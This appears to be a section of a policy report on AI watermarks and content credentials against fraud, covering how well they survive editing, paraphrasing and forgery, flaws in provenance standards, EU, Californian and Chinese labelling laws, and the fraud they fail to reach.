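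Text watermarks can survive light editing. *ByteMark* (2026) tested five methods after deleting about 15% of the words in a text or inserting 15% more tokens at random. For four of them, the detector still scored a watermarked text higher than a human-written one more than 95% of the time. It could still miss more than 5% of edited texts, because many could score below the threshold it uses to avoid false alarms.

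Paraphrasing damages watermarks far more. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) used a small language model to paraphrase texts marked by three methods. Of the 200 paraphrases of texts whose marks the detector had found, 199 lost their marks. *VOW* (2026) used a much newer model to paraphrase and also found that no scheme it tested stayed reliably detectable.

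Tamim and Khan's detectors missed 70% to 83% of the marked texts even before any rewording. This probably reflects their set-up more than watermarks in general, since they used small models and had only 30 original texts per method. They cite an earlier study in which SynthID-Text's detection rate was 99.8% on untouched text and 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. A court needs an error rate that applies to the text in question, which is hard to supply when results differ so much between tests. The open-source version of SynthID-Text also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts as AI-made, though Google's own system may do better.

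People can often remove watermarks from pictures. Nemecek and colleagues cite a 2024 competition whose winners stripped several kinds of watermark while keeping image quality high, and a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible marks. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks harder. The added difficulty matters less to a fraudster who can buy the service on a forum, and requests for watermark removal on forums have grown.

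Forgery is more dangerous for innocent people. Gowal and colleagues list it among the main threats to a watermark, because a forged mark could tie incriminating material to someone who had nothing to do with it. They try to prevent this by making each mark depend on the image it marks. In its 2026 blog post *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, Microsoft warned of attacks that make real recordings look synthetic and synthetic ones look real. A false AI mark on a genuine recording would add to the liar's dividend by making it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake.

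Content credentials have security flaws of their own. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that an attacker could replace the time stamp on a signed file without detection. An attacker could also change the recorded location on pictures from one phone. After a researcher got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, one official checking tool still showed the image's signature as valid, while another showed it as invalid. Some genuine files also stopped passing the check within a year because their certificates had expired. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for legal evidence.

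Checking both kinds of mark catches some of these deceptions. Nemecek and colleagues made pictures whose credentials implied human work but whose pixels carried an AI watermark. Software that compared the two classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including ones that had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The test did not include deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Microsoft also recommends linking watermarks to credentials, so that a watermark can help recover a stripped credential.

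### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code explains how companies can comply. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) summarises its approach as combining signed metadata with invisible watermarks. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission's list did not include the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The legal duty applies whether or not a company signs, but it is harder to enforce against a company with little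 business in Europe.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day in August. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), it covers services that create or alter images, video or audio and have more than a million monthly users. It therefore doesn't cover scam emails written by a chatbot. The National Law Review lists the services' main duties as adding a hidden mark, offering an optional visible one and providing a free detection tool. *California Assembly Bill 853* requires large online platforms to check for standard provenance data starting in January 2027. Makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer hidden marks on new products starting in 2028.

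China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI output and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider and gives the content a reference number. A user may ask for output without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. This record-keeping duty comes closer to tracing people than the European and Californian duties do, because it links some unlabelled output to a customer. Foreign police would still need the provider or the Chinese authorities to cooperate to see the record.

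### Frauds that marks don't reach

Much of the fraud described earlier would escape these rules. A live call has no file to carry a credential. A cloned voice could contain a watermark, but the victim's phone would have to detect it and warn the victim before they paid. The Arup employee saw the fake finance chief through conferencing software and had no video file to check.

Romance scammers usually move their victims to private messages. An encrypted messaging service can't inspect pictures on its servers, and many apps compress pictures in ways that strip credentials. A watermark may survive compression, but the victim has to be suspicious enough to check for one.

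Open-weight models are the largest gap in watermarking because someone who runs a model privately can usually turn off its watermark. Nemecek and colleagues did this with the one built into Stable Diffusion XL before they added their own. Offenders who do the same are also likely to be those most worried about being traced.

Marks are more useful when a file goes to an institution that checks every submission, such as a bank that asks new customers for a picture of their passport. Suppose, with invented figures, that fraudsters submit 1,000 AI-made passport pictures. Of these, 400 come from generators that add a watermark, and 360 of those still carry it when submitted. Half of the 360 go to banks that look for the watermark, and those banks reject all 180. If providers can match half of the rejected pictures to an account, and a third of those accounts lead to a real person, police identify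 30 forgers.

In this example, marking stops 18% of the forgeries but exposes only 3% of the forgers. The rejections still make it harder for fraudsters to hide, because they deny them accounts in false names. Fraudsters would then move to generators that don't mark their output, and both percentages would fall. Detectors that look for other traces of AI could catch some of the remaining forgeries, but with more errors.

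### Making unmarked files suspicious

Supporters of content credentials can reply that the credentials can help even if criminals don't use them. If legitimate cameras and programs sign their files, people can be more suspicious of unsigned files. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, observes that missing C2PA data can already lower trust in a file.

How well this works depends on how many honest files carry a credential. Suppose that 1% of the pictures a bank receives are fake and that no fake has a valid credential:

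| Honest pictures with a credential | Chance that a picture without one is fake |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 50% |

If one in five honest customers sends a picture with a credential, the bank can infer almost nothing from a missing one. If 95% do, a missing credential justifies a closer look, but five out of six customers flagged this way will be innocent. They may have an older phone, or have sent the picture through an app that stripped the record. Platforms on the open internet often lose credentials, so coverage there is still far from 95%.

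A bank could do this sooner by accepting only pictures taken and signed inside its own app. This would keep out many images that came straight from a generator, but not a forged card held up to the camera, because the credential would correctly record that a phone had photographed it.
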